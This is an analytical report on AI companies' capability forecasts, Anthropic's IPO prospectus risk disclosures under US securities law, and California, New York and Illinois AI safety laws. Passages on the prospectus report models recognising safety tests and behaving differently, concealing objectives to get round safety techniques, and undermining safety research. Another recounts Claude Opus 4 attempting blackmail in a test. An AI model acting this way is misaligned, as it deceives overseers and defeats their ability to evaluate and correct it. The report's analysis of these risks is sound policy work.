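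OpenAI published evidence with its announcement. In mid-August, its research staff used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Agents' success rates generally rose between January and July. But in the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI called its measurements preliminary and warned that research as a whole probably wouldn't speed up in proportion to them.

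An intern also needs help, so the interventions don't refute the claim. The time scale is a bigger problem, since eight hours is one working day and the definition mentions a few days. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded and excluded those with unclear outcomes, which could inflate the success rate if agents fail more often on tasks that are hard to assess. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1-workday figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that runs all night without making progress would also raise it. OpenAI may well have met its target, but outsiders can't verify that.

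OpenAI could avoid this problem in March 2028 by saying now what would count as an automated researcher. Harvey described the goal as an AI that can handle entire research projects autonomously. In September, OpenAI described a researcher that works under human supervision. These could be very different systems, and if the company waits until the deadline to choose a definition, it can choose the one that fits what it has built.

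OpenAI's other forecast, of "very small discoveries" in 2026, seems to have been too cautious. In September the company announced a proof of a Millennium Prize problem, which would be a major discovery if the proof is correct.

### Clark's estimates

Clark's forecast is the most useful in the table, because he gave probabilities and showed his reasoning. He expects no fully automated AI research in 2026. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, his two figures imply that if it hasn't happened by then, the chance of it happening during 2028 is

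$$\frac{0.6-0.3}{1-0.3}\approx 43\%.$$

He relied mostly on public evidence. In September 2024, the best AI system could reproduce the results of 21.5% of the hardest papers in a test called CORE-Bench, and by December 2025 the figure was 95.5%. Another test, run by Anthropic, measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. Claude Opus 4 managed a 2.9-fold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview managed a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

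Clark also included evidence against his view. When AI systems had to fine-tune small models, the best scored 25% to 28%, against 51% for the versions human teams made. Mathematicians used a Google system on about 700 open problems and got 13 solutions, only one of which they found interesting. Clark doesn't think AI can invent radically new ideas yet. He is betting that AI research rarely needs them, because most of it consists of scaling systems up and fixing what breaks.

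Although he gave numbers, it will be hard to judge whether the event he forecast has happened, because he defined it as a system "powerful enough that it could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". In 2028, a company could claim that its model meets this description without ever having let it try to build one.

He also gave these figures in his own newsletter. Anthropic's document on the same subject, which he and Favaro published a month later, included no probability or date for such a system. Anyone who read only the company's official statements would have missed its co-founder's best estimate.

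### Outside forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, economists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts "fall far short" of AI leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In spring 2026, the typical expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do agree, the typical expert expected this to happen in 2050, and the superforecasters'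 date was 2047. The experts' two answers together put the chance of agreement by 2050 at about 40%.

Clark's event could happen decades before the panel's. A system that could do AI research but was bad at law or teaching would meet his definition but not the panel's. So part of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from the different definitions, and nobody has asked both groups the same question.

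The panel has underestimated progress on nearer events. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how well AI would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, and the institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that its median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader pointed out that 33% meant five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together already solved three, though no single model had solved more than one. The experts' forecast was still too low, but by less than the percentages suggest.

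The expert panel's forecasts were too slow again in spring 2026. In April and May, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of up to 3.4 hours. METR's result for Mythos Preview, 3.1 hours, came out before the survey closed. The panel's white paper also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. OpenAI announced its proof the year after the paper came out.

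Not all outside forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that participants in its 2025 survey were about right on benchmarks, but underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

The panel has underestimated how well AI performs in tests, while Amodei overestimated how quickly programmers everywhere would rely on it. Both errors could occur together if AI improves fast and most organisations adopt it slowly. Planners could reasonably give the companies' forecasts more weight than the panel's on what the companies' next models will be able to do, and less weight on how soon everyone else's work will change.

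### Selection, incentives and self-grading

In November 2025, Greenblatt knew of no company other than Anthropic with an official date for AGI. Any record of published forecasts will therefore include Anthropic's mistakes but omit most of its competitors'. It will also omit private forecasts that companies never mentioned again.

Successful forecasts are easier to remember than failed ones. Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that in 2019 he and his colleagues had predicted that within five years models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code. He told Patel that progress had gone roughly as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". These memories may well be accurate, but outsiders would need the original documents, including the failed predictions, to check them. An error of a year or two is also large for a forecast that powerful AI will arrive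 in two years.

Companies also have an interest in whether their forecasts are judged accurate. Amodei benefits if people think AI is improving quickly and that he saw it coming. A company can also make some of its forecasts come true. If its engineers use AI for everything, partly to test their own product, the share of code that AI writes will rise even if they get little more done. OpenAI's research targets are plans as much as forecasts, so meeting one would show that the company can carry out a plan, not that it can foresee how AI will affect the world.

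People outside the companies also grade themselves. Greenblatt estimated that he would have earned "a little over 1 bit" of credit from Amodei's missed forecast, meaning the result should roughly double the odds that his view was the better one. But he calculated this afterwards, using a probability he thinks he would have given beforehand.

### What a useful forecast would contain

Zach Stein-Perlman, who has assessed AI companies' safety practices, asked them to publish forecasts of when their models will be able to do particular things. In an online discussion of his ideas, one participant thought such forecasts would do little harm even if they leaked, except that people might demand more oversight. Another warned that a government that learned more might merge the companies into a national project to develop AI faster. The EU's code of practice already requires some forecasts, but a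 company could publish far more.

A company should start with forecasts for the next 3 to 12 months, as Greenblatt suggested, because outsiders can use those results to decide how far to trust its forecasts for later years. Each forecast should define the event and give a date, a probability and the range of estimates among the company's staff. An outside auditor should decide whether the event happened, using internal records if necessary, and the company should publish every result, including the misses.

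Critics can encourage developers to publish forecasts by not condemning every one that turns out wrong, since a company that gives ten events a 70% chance should expect about three of them not to happen. Greenblatt worried that his own article might discourage companies from making specific predictions, and promised to praise chief executives who made meaningful short-term predictions.

Amodei's forecast about code would have been easy to publish in this form. In March 2025, Anthropic could have given a 65% chance that Claude would write at least 90% of the lines merged into the company's codebase by the end of September, and named an auditor to count them. Nobody would then have had to argue about what Amodei meant. By Greenblatt's estimate, Claude fell short of 90%, so the forecast would have received a Brier score of 0.42.

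## What a stock-market prospectus makes a company say

When a company first sells shares to the public, investors can sue over a misleading prospectus without showing that the company meant to deceive them. These rules are much stricter than those for a forecast like Amodei's about code, which nobody could sue Anthropic over just because it was vague. Anthropic sent a draft prospectus confidentially to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, on 1 June 2026, and filed a public version on 26 October. In both, it warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

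Anthropic went ahead with the sale anyway, selling 980 million shares at \$83 each, above the \$70 to \$78 it had projected earlier in November, and raising \$81.3 billion (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Trading began on 19 November at \$111.50. The shares closed that day at just over \$97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

### What Anthropic told investors

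Anthropic told investors that it expects to build what it calls "Powerful AI", which "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains". *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, a Reuters story in The Business Times based on the draft, adds that such systems would control laboratory equipment and robots and run for weeks with little or no human help. This description is close to the definition in Amodei's 2024 essay. Reuters doesn't mention a date by which Anthropic expects such systems, although Anthropic had given the White House one in 2025.

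The extinction warning was conditional on AI systems being misused, replicated or weaponised, or operating with a high degree of autonomy, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). High autonomy is not a remote possibility, since Anthropic's definition of powerful AI includes it.

Anthropic was more specific about recursive self-improvement. Its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that misaligned models could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models. Such flaws could be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic also said that new models might arrive too quickly for it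 to evaluate and safeguard them.

Anthropic also acknowledged in the draft that models may recognise a safety test and behave differently during it, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports this statement and a warning that some capabilities may come to light only after release, when they have already caused serious incidents. According to Nolan, Anthropic said that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result".

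This last admission is one of the most useful in the document, because outsiders now know from Anthropic itself that a new model's passing its alignment tests may mean less each year. Pachocki had said much the same about auditing methods, but he said it in an essay, and investors could not sue OpenAI over that as they could over a prospectus.

Anthropic also warned that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). This fear is realistic because victims in an ordinary negligence case have to show that the company could have foreseen the kind of harm they suffered, and an essay by its chief executive about such harm makes that easy. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models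 capable of catastrophic harm.

### From the draft to the sale

Journalists saw the confidential draft in late September. Byron Deeter, whose firm had invested in Anthropic, played down the warnings on CNBC, saying people were "just reacting to a draft". But Anthropic kept the extinction warning in the public version a month later. It also lengthened the risk section from about 80 of 261 pages to 93 of 335.

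At least one warning became broader. In the draft, Anthropic said that AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that could harm society and destabilise the geopolitical order. In the public filing, it added that this could happen "both within and between countries" and could erode trust.

Anthropic amended the filing again on 2 November. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) describes the changes as financial. The company added its third-quarter results and filled in a table of contractual obligations, totaling \$895.4 billion, that it had left blank through five confidential amendments. The publication's analysts look for edits that resemble responses to SEC comments, and they report none in the warnings about AI. That is weak evidence that the warnings stayed the same, since the analysts focused mainly on the missing numbers.

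### Anthropic and SpaceX

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, sold shares to the public in June. Risk factors take up about 38 of the 277 pages in the main body of its prospectus, or 14%. The figure for Anthropic was 31% in the draft and 28% in the public filing. Part of the difference may be that SpaceX also has to describe its rocket and satellite businesses. The difference doesn't simply reflect how worried the two chief executives are about AI, since Musk, who runs SpaceX, has warned about it for years.

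The length of a risk section is a poor measure of candour. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compared the number of words in several companies' risk sections. Anthropic's had 69,800, while Meta's had 15,600 when it went public. But the quantum computing company Quantinuum's had 50,400, although few people think its machines threaten human survival. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies planning to go public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

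The content of the warnings is a better basis for comparison. Wang and Soni write that few companies, if any, had ever warned investors that their technology could cause human extinction. If lawyers routinely added such warnings, other AI companies would probably have included them already.

### What a company must include

The SEC's rules for what goes into a prospectus are called Regulation S-K. Item 105 requires the company to discuss the material factors that make an investment "speculative or risky". The company must explain each risk concisely, under a heading that describes it, and put generic risks at the end. If the section is longer than 15 pages, the company must also summarise it in no more than two pages. Item 105 doesn't require the company to say how likely any of the risks are.

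A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it important. The Supreme Court set this standard in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), and added that the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), it held that courts should weigh the probability of an uncertain event against its magnitude. A small chance of losing the whole company can therefore be material even if the same chance of losing one customer isn't.

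Investors can enforce these rules by suing under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which applies to the registration statement, the full filing that contains the prospectus. They can sue if, when the filing took effect, it misstated a material fact, or left out one that the rules required or that was necessary to keep the rest from being misleading. They usually don't have to show that they read the document. Directors, underwriters and the executives who signed it can avoid liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company can't.

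An investor who bought at price $P$ can recover at most

$$D=\min(P,O)-V,$$

where $O$ is the offering price and $V$ is the share's value when the investor sues, or the price they got if they had already sold it. Someone who bought Anthropic at \$111.50 and sued when the shares were worth \$60 could claim \$23, because only the fall from \$83 counts. If the holders of all 980 million shares could claim the same amount, Anthropic would owe about \$22.5 billion. It could reduce this by proving that something other than the misleading statement caused part of the fall.

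A company has a strong incentive to mention every danger in its prospectus, but a much weaker one to say which dangers it takes seriously. Investors can sue a company over a risk it left out, but they rarely have a case against it for warning them too much. A long list of risks therefore protects Anthropic whether its executives worry about extinction a lot or hardly at all.

Liability may also have made Anthropic more likely to mention extinction because its staff had talked about it publicly. If the prospectus had omitted the subject, anyone suing the company could have cited years of essays by its chief executive. A company whose leaders had kept the same fears private would have the same legal duty, but a breach would be much harder to prove.

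### Opinions and forecasts

Most expectations about superintelligence are opinions, and in *Omnicare* (2015) the Supreme Court explained how Section 11 treats opinions. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. The US government later sued it over payments from drug makers, and investors sued because the opinion seemed wrong.

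The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still lead to liability if the company doesn't really hold it, or if it contains a false statement of fact. It can also mislead by omission. A reader who sees "we believe our conduct is lawful" will assume the company has a reasonable basis for its belief. If the company never consulted a lawyer, or knew the government disagreed, leaving that out might deceive the reader.

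But a company doesn't have to report every doubt. In the Court's example, one junior lawyer thinks a practice is illegal and six senior colleagues approve it. The company can say it believes the practice is lawful without mentioning the junior lawyer, even if that lawyer later proves right.

Forecasts have less legal protection in an initial public offering than they do later. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour that shields many forward-looking statements from private lawsuits, for example when they come with meaningful warnings. Congress excluded initial public offerings, perhaps because outsiders know least about companies selling shares for the first time. The courts' own "bespeaks caution" doctrine can still protect a forecast that comes with specific warnings, but lawyers prefer not to rely on it.

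A company preparing to go public has good reason to avoid a sentence like "we expect powerful AI by early 2027". If the date slipped and the shares fell, investors could argue that the company never had a reasonable basis for the forecast. The same sentence would be safer a year later in an annual report. This is a drawback for people who want developers to publish dates, because investors would have the strongest legal remedy against an insincere date if it appeared in the prospectus.

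### The quiet period

US law also limits what a company may say outside the prospectus. Before the public filing, it generally can't offer shares to the public. After filing, it can invite interest, but written offers have to take the form of a prospectus. It can't sell any shares until the registration statement takes effect, as The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO* explains. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly, to include publicity that might stir up interest in the shares even if it doesn't mention them.

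Lawyers call this the quiet period, and companies tend to say very little during it. Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential submission in June with a short notice that the rules specifically permit. The notice said that the price and number of shares had not yet been set. Columnist Michael Hiltzik sent the company questions about the public filing in October, and it declined to comment, citing the quiet-period rules, according to his Los Angeles Times piece *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*.

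The rules evidently didn't stop Anthropic from commenting on AI policy. Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September, after the company had submitted a draft to the SEC, and spoke at the United Nations later that month. Calling for a slowdown is an unusual way to promote shares, so he probably ran little legal risk. But sceptics who think such warnings are marketing would have to regard the essay as publicity for the share sale.

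In 2004, shortly before Google's first share sale, *Playboy* published an interview with the company's founders. Google dealt with the problem this created by adding the whole interview to its prospectus, which made the company liable for what the founders had said. An AI company could voluntarily add its chief executive's essays about risk to its prospectus, which would show investors that the company stood behind the essays.

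### Risks that have already happened

A company can mislead investors by saying that something might happen when it already has. In 2018, Google found that a bug in its social network had exposed users' private data to outside developers. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021, a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, allowed investors to sue over this. It reasoned that warnings can mislead people if they describe risks as purely hypothetical when some may already have come true.

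The same court applied the rule to Facebook in 2023. Facebook had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data, although it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. In 2015 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, had taken nearly the opposite view in a case about the restaurant company Yum! Brands, reasoning that risk factors warn about the future, so nobody should read them as a report on the present. These rulings decided whether the investors' claims could go ahead, not whether a company had to pay. The cases arose under a law that, unlike Section 11, requires proof of intent or recklessness, but the question of what misleads a reader is similar.

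Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, in the Ninth Circuit, reported several of its risks as events that had already happened. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the filing describes a September 2025 incident in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 targets and got into a few of them. Anthropic also mentioned recent incidents in which AI systems had acted outside their instructions.

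Anthropic's warning about blackmail is more open to criticism. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that Anthropic said future models could show "behaviour resembling blackmail", and that this was a concern about advanced systems, not a claim about Claude's current behaviour. But Anthropic's researchers had reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in a test. A lawyer for investors could argue that the warning presented something that had already happened as hypothetical. Anthropic could answer that a staged test isn't an incident, and that it had published the result itself.

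This part of the law encourages candour because it rewards a company for disclosing that a problem has happened, rather than saying only that it might. This is the information outsiders most need. The law gives companies less reason to describe harms that have never happened, including extinction.

### Would leaving out a 10% estimate mislead investors?

Evan Hubinger said in September that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. If Anthropic left this estimate out of its prospectus, an investor who wanted to sue over the omission would face several obstacles.

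The investor would first need a rule that required the company to disclose the number, or a statement that was misleading without it. Item 105 covers the risk of extinction but not an employee's estimate of it, so the investor would have to argue that the warning itself was misleading. Anthropic wrote that AI "could" pose existential risks, which is compatible with a probability of either 0.1% or 10%. It also wrote that people had raised such concerns "both within our organization" and outside it, so a careful reader would not have concluded that everyone at Anthropic thought the danger was negligible.

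The number would also have to be material. Anthropic was worth about \$1.5 trillion at the offering price, and 10% of that is \$150 billion, which sounds like something that an investor would want to know. But extinction is a peculiar financial risk. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that if Anthropic kills everyone, its shares and its bonds will perform identically. So will every other investment. Let $p$ be the probability of extinction, $V$ what Anthropic's shares pay if people survive, and $B$ what the best alternative pays. A purely financial investor should choose Anthropic when

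$$(1-p)V>(1-p)B,$$

and $p$ cancels out. Someone who puts extinction at 10% has a reason to spend more and save less, but no reason to prefer a supermarket's shares to Anthropic's. The State of AI, a small news site, had predicted this difficulty before the filing. It said that extinction was either the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error, and that competent lawyers could argue for either.

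The investor has a better argument, which is that a senior safety researcher's estimate of the danger is material because of what it implies about events that people would survive. If he is right that the danger is above 10%, then lesser disasters, lawsuits and a government order to stop training are also more likely. Suppose that his estimate makes an investor raise the chance of such an order by 20 percentage points, and that an order would halve Anthropic's value. Anthropic's shares would then be worth 10% less, while the supermarket's would hardly change.

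*Omnicare* matters if Anthropic expressed an opinion. If it had written that it believed the risk of extinction was remote, it would have had trouble leaving out Hubinger's view. He leads its alignment research, so he is far more senior than the junior lawyer in the Court's example. He also isn't obviously in a minority, since his colleague Samuel Marks had said that senior staff were the most concerned. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. But "could pose" gives no opinion about how large the risk is, which is one advantage of such wording to a company.

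Finally, newspapers around the world had already printed Hubinger's estimate, and Wang and Soni repeated it in their story about the draft, so it was part of the total mix of information before anyone bought a share. An investor who actually knew about an omission can't recover under Section 11.

Leaving out Hubinger's 10% estimate was therefore probably lawful, but largely because he had already posted it online. If the board had instead seen a confidential survey in which the typical executive put the chance of extinction at 30%, and the prospectus had said that "some" employees held this concern, investors would have a serious case. They would still have to find out about the survey, though, and a company can avoid such a case by never conducting one.

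### Does the filing play the danger down?

The State of AI had also predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophic risks in business language, and Anthropic mostly did. For instance, Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes the company as saying that if its models outpaced its safeguards, this could lead to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". A reader new to the subject might think these were all about equally bad.

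Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic considerably played down the danger. He complains that it mentioned existential risk briefly and "only in the passive voice", treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and tried to sound like a normal company. He also thinks it understated how much it would sacrifice for safety. By his reading, its core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this.

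Hiltzik is wrong about the grammar, because the verb is active in the sentence he quotes, which says that "sufficiently advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society". Anthropic also said who had raised the concerns, including people in its own organisation. But his main point still holds. Hubinger had written "we really do earnestly believe" about the danger of extinction. In the sentences that reporters quoted from the prospectus, Anthropic said that various people had concerns or that advanced systems could pose risks, but it never introduced either statement with "we believe".

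"Concerns exist within our organisation" is certainly true, but a range of staff estimates would have been just as true and told readers more. A securities lawyer could still defend the vaguer wording. Under *Omnicare*, a company is answerable for opinions it claims to hold, and Anthropic's 5,300 employees don't have a single belief about extinction. "We believe there is a 10% risk" might misrepresent those who think it is 1% or 50%.

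Mowshowitz may also expect too much of a prospectus. Anthropic told investors that its tests were becoming less reliable, that its models were doing its safety research and that there might be no insurer able to cover a catastrophe. Those disclosures are more specific and more useful to outsiders than the word "existential".

### A statement of risks to everyone else

Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, has a different complaint, that a prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but not to other people. He wants Anthropic to file a second document, a Public Risk Statement, about the harm its products could do to workers, customers and bystanders.

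He bases the proposal on a register of 103 AI risks he assembled with the charity Oxfam from investigations, court cases and news reports. It records who suffered each harm and how ready the remedies are. Its cases include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, and a Polish doctor who became less skilled after relying on an algorithm. When he compared the register with Anthropic's prospectus, he found that the company mentioned overreliance on AI once and never mentioned the loss of human skills. In the statement he proposes, a company would have to say who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

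Anthropic already has a similar legal duty. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' interests against those of people its conduct affects. Delaware law requires it to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has served those people. Chakravorti says that Anthropic's reports so far describe effort rather than results.

Some of the harms in his examples had nothing to do with Anthropic. The company could hardly account for a Dutch government algorithm, and a long list of the industry's failures would tell readers little about Claude. A statement limited to Anthropic's own products and research would be more useful. Enforcement is another weakness. In Delaware, only shareholders above a minimum holding can sue over how a public benefit corporation balances its duties, so the Dutch claimant and the Polish doctor couldn't sue.

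His examples also concern past harms, which are easier to verify than forecasts. But Anthropic's expectations would also fit naturally in a Public Risk Statement. A company that has to explain how it affects the public could reasonably include its estimate of how likely it is to kill people, without having to describe that risk in terms of its share price.

The New Republic (2026) makes the related argument that ordinary users deserve the same warning as investors. Anthropic told investors that the effects of regular use on mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour "are not yet fully understood". Anyone can read the prospectus for free, but the risk section alone would take more than four and a half hours at 250 words a minute. A sentence on Claude's sign-up page would reach far more users.

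### Warnings without commitments

None of these warnings obliges Anthropic to do anything about the danger. Under securities law, a company can tell investors that its product may destroy the world and keep building it. David Hsu of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School told CBS News that investors were being asked to pay for increasingly independent AI systems, although Anthropic admitted its safety work might not keep up.

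People who receive the warning can do little about it except refuse to buy shares. Hiltzik explains that Anthropic's seven founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. A separate trust with no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, which may restrain the founders, but public shareholders can't outvote either the founders or the trust.

On the eve of trading, about 80 researchers, executives and academics published a statement calling Anthropic reckless, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026). They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. A more candid prospectus wouldn't have been much of an improvement for people who think nobody should be building this technology.

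On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would pace the training and deployment of its systems for as long as it needed to be confident that they were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes his message, in which he also said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure."

That is much firmer than what Anthropic had told investors. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that the company won't slow the frontier on its own, apart from letting in outside evaluators, and that the rest depends on the whole industry. In the draft, Anthropic had called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models inherent to staying at the frontier. Both statements could be true if its safety work never takes long enough to interrupt the releases. If it does, Anthropic will have given either investors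 or the public the wrong impression.

The law also treats the two statements differently. Amodei made his promise after the registration statement had taken effect, so Section 11 doesn't cover it. Investors could sue under the general rule against securities fraud, but they would have to prove that he misled them knowingly or recklessly. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on broad assurances of good behaviour, which they regard as puffery.

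Anthropic could have put the promise in the prospectus with a test that outsiders could apply, such as not releasing a model until outside evaluators had had 60 days to examine it. If Anthropic had no such policy when the filing took effect, investors could have sued over a false statement. If it abandoned the policy later, it would have had to tell them.

Going public at least means that Anthropic now has to include risk factors in every annual report and disclose material changes each quarter. If its tests keep getting less reliable, or its models take over more of the safety research, investors can compare each year's wording with the last. Securities law places no such duty on a developer that stays private, however powerful its AI becomes.

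## What laws and regulators require companies to say

Three American states have passed laws on AI risk that apply to large developers, whether or not they are publicly traded. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois is phasing in SB 315 over 2027 and 2028. In the European Union, several leading developers have signed a code of practice that helps them comply with the AI Act. All three laws and the code require companies to describe how they manage dangerous models. Only the EU code requires its signatories to give a regulator an estimate of when they will build more dangerous ones.

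### What California requires

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, and most of its requirements apply to those with annual revenue above \$500 million. The law, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these large developers to publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards they use and how they respond to incidents. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

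The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than \$1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as extortion without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. This definition would cover a takeover by AI but not mass unemployment, so a company that expected AI to replace most office workers by 2030 could leave that out of everything the law makes it publish.

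A company could also leave out when it expects superintelligence and how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. It has to report what it found when it assessed a particular model, but not what it expects its models to be able to do in three years.

Unreleased models get less public scrutiny. A developer that keeps a model for its own staff doesn't have to publish a report on it. Instead, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The office has to restrict access to these summaries, and the public can't get them through a records request. Late amendments removed the internal assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements, according to a California Legislature analysis. An earlier draft would also have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly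 committee analysis, but the law doesn't.

### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 also forbids developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. This is the closest the law comes to regulating what companies say about their expectations. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an executive's sincere claim that a model was harmless might not qualify if the executive had ignored test results that suggested otherwise.

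Suppose a company tells the public that its newest model is almost certain to stay under control, while its own safety team puts the chance of losing control at 20%. California's attorney general could argue that the company had misled people and had no reasonable basis for the statement. The case would be much weaker if the company had said nothing about the danger.

A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a LessWrong post, worried that the ban would lead companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, especially when their view went against prevailing opinion, but didn't claim to know how courts would interpret it. The ban shouldn't worry someone like Evan Hubinger, who stated his own estimate and explained how he saw the danger, but a cautious company lawyer could still advise executives to say less. The published framework limits how far a company can follow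 that advice, though only on the subjects the framework has to cover.

The ban may also miss the statements that Jacob Coxon complained about. It applies to statements about risk from a developer's "frontier models", which the law defines as models that somebody has already trained. An executive might worry mainly about later models, as Hubinger did, but tell a newspaper that superintelligence would be perfectly safe. That executive could argue that the statement wasn't about any model the law covers.

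Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and only from large developers. The maximum is \$1 million per violation, down from \$10 million in an earlier version of the bill. Anthropic raised more than \$80 billion in its share sale, so a large developer is more likely to worry about the embarrassment of losing a case than about the fine.

### Who can blow the whistle

California's whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from their company's activities to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and tell the person who made a report each month what it has done in response.

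These rules would have done little for Coxon. He worked on pretraining, so he probably wasn't a covered employee. He also posted his warning on X, and the law doesn't specifically protect public posts, even by covered employees, as Hubinger may well be. SB 53 stops companies from using contracts to keep covered employees from going to the authorities, but it has no similar rule against agreements never to criticise the company in public, like the one OpenAI once asked departing staff to sign.

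The attorney general will publish anonymised, aggregated information about whistleblower reports every year from 2027. If 40 employees warned that their companies were unprepared for superintelligence, the public might learn that there were 40 reports, but not which companies they concerned.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York has followed it closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily rewritten version on 27 March 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

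The New York State Senate's rewritten *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same ban on misleading statements as California's law, with the same exception. The two laws differ mostly in small ways. New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject in its framework, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. In New York, a company has 72 hours to report a serious incident rather than 15 days, and repeated violations can cost up to \$3 million each.

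New York also requires large developers to file a "disclosure statement" every two years, but this only identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and people whom officials can contact. The summaries of internal risk go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The bill was meant to exempt these summaries from public records requests, but it cites the wrong section, so a journalist who requested them might be able to argue that the exemption doesn't apply.

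The first version of New York's bill included outside audits and whistleblower protections. Legislators removed both, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Illinois kept both in SB 315, which passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, MeriTalk reports. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The law requires an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates, as California's SB 53 already does, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this as going further than California's rules. The main difference between the two states' laws is that Illinois requires audits.

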